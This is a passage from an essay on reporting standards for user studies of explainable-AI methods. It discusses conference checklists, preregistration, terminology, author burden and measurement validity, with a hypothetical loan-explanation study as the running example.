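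Authors also answered "yes" to the questions about human participants less than a third as often as to other groups of questions. Many papers have no participants, so this may not indicate poor reporting. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) estimates that about 12% of papers at recent AAAI conferences and 6% at NeurIPS collected original data from people. The share is probably higher at EMNLP, where researchers often use annotators, but "not applicable" could still be the correct answer for many papers.

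The more serious gap in the evidence is that Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check "yes" answers against the sections that authors have to cite for them. They did find papers that cited a limitations section as a discussion of risks, although it covered only technical details. An author could similarly cite a methods section that never defines the property.

Some evidence also suggests that checklists help. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, examined 10,405 responses to an earlier checklist and found signs that authors reported several technical details more often after it was introduced in 2020, though other changes in the field could have contributed. Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because better papers report more, but authors who notice the pattern have a reason to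 answer "yes" whenever they can.

Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for justifications, which would stop authors from leaving them blank but might just make them longer. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tested a language model that checked authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist. In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper to it twice, and their justifications tended to be much longer the second time. Some authors probably added useful details. But the researchers showed that fabricated justifications could raise the model's scores, so neither length nor automatic approval is a reliable sign of a good answer.

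It would be better to ask for the information itself, with the property and the participants' question side by side, so reviewers can spot a mismatch. NeurIPS publishes the final checklists with accepted papers, so researchers could also use the answers later to count how many explanation studies name and define their property.

### What preregistration would add

In preregistration, researchers deposit a dated plan before they collect data. The researchers in the loan study could have registered satisfaction as the primary outcome, along with the exact question and the way they would average the ratings. Readers could then check that the researchers had not picked satisfaction after seeing that it gave the best result. Without a plan, readers have only the researchers' word that there were no other ratings.

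Many researchers who run user studies may not know how preregistration works. *Embracing Transparency* (2024) reports interviews with 18 early-career researchers in human-computer interaction. One thought that somebody had to approve a method before data collection could begin, and another thought that researchers could not change it after registering. Ordinary preregistration requires no approval, and researchers can depart from their plan if they disclose the changes. Collaborators in psychology, where preregistration is highly valued, had asked one participant to preregister a study. The sample is small, but it suggests that training and colleagues' expectations could encourage preregistration.

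Some researchers doubt that preregistration is necessary. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that other kinds of openness may also deter questionable practices. Researchers can give clear reasons for their hypotheses and analyses, publish their data and materials, and show that their conclusions survive other reasonable analyses. This would work well for many choices in the loan study. For example, anyone with the individual ratings could check whether the result depended on averaging them. But readers couldn't tell from the published data whether the researchers had asked a question and then left it out of the file.

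A reporting statement should therefore include an item on whether a plan exists and where to find it, but should not make a plan compulsory. Even following a plan exactly would not solve the problem in the original abstract, because the researchers could have registered a plan to measure "interpretability" by asking about satisfaction.

### Other objections to a standard

Researchers have no agreed vocabulary for these properties. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list seven earlier surveys or frameworks that proposed their own definitions, and complain that such work rarely reuses existing ones. The lack of agreed terms would be a serious problem for a standard that made authors choose from a fixed list, but the proposed statement lets them use any term as long as they define it and print the question or task. If one team tests "interpretability" and another tests "understanding", but both ask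 participants to predict the model's output, reviewers can group the two studies. They would still have to read the definitions, so agreed terms would save them time.

The burden on authors is a more practical concern. Magnusson and colleagues found that the 44% of papers that gathered new data were 5% less likely to be accepted than the rest. Most new datasets have nothing to do with explanations, so this doesn't show that user studies harm a paper's chances. But few papers on explanation methods include a user study, and even a small deterrent could reduce the number further. If only authors who run user studies have to fill in another form, some may decide not to run one.

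Conferences could reduce this problem by requiring an answer to the question about the property for every paper that claims its explanations are easier to understand. Authors without a user study would have to write that they had not tested the claim. Those with one would need little extra time, because they should already know most of the answers. The loan statement's nine short entries take up less than a page. The NeurIPS checklist does not count towards the 2026 nine-page limit for the main text.

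Software could save further time. Leguy and colleagues note that researchers very rarely share the interfaces they build for these studies. Their tool, WebXAII, stores the structure of an experiment in a configuration file. If authors published this file with the texts and images participants saw, they would not have to describe each screen, because other researchers could reconstruct the screens themselves.

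Some items do not apply to qualitative studies. Suppose the loan researchers had begun by interviewing ten officers about what they wanted from an explanation. They might have had no property in mind, no comparison condition and no primary outcome. Treating these as omissions would discourage useful work, so authors need to be able to write "not applicable" and say why. Both conference checklists already allow this answer.

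The other items still matter for interviews. Readers need to know what the researchers asked, what the officers had seen and whom they might represent. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* found that none of the 27 qualitative studies in its sample gave a reason for the number of participants. Interviewers can give one without a statistical calculation, for example that they stopped when new interviews no longer produced new ideas.

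The strongest objection is that naming a property does not make its measure valid, and no reporting standard can change that. If the loan researchers used the satisfaction question to measure comprehensibility, item 2 would only require them to give evidence that satisfied officers also understand the model, or to say that they had none. To learn whether satisfied officers do understand it, the researchers would still need experiments that compare officers' ratings with their predictions and decisions.
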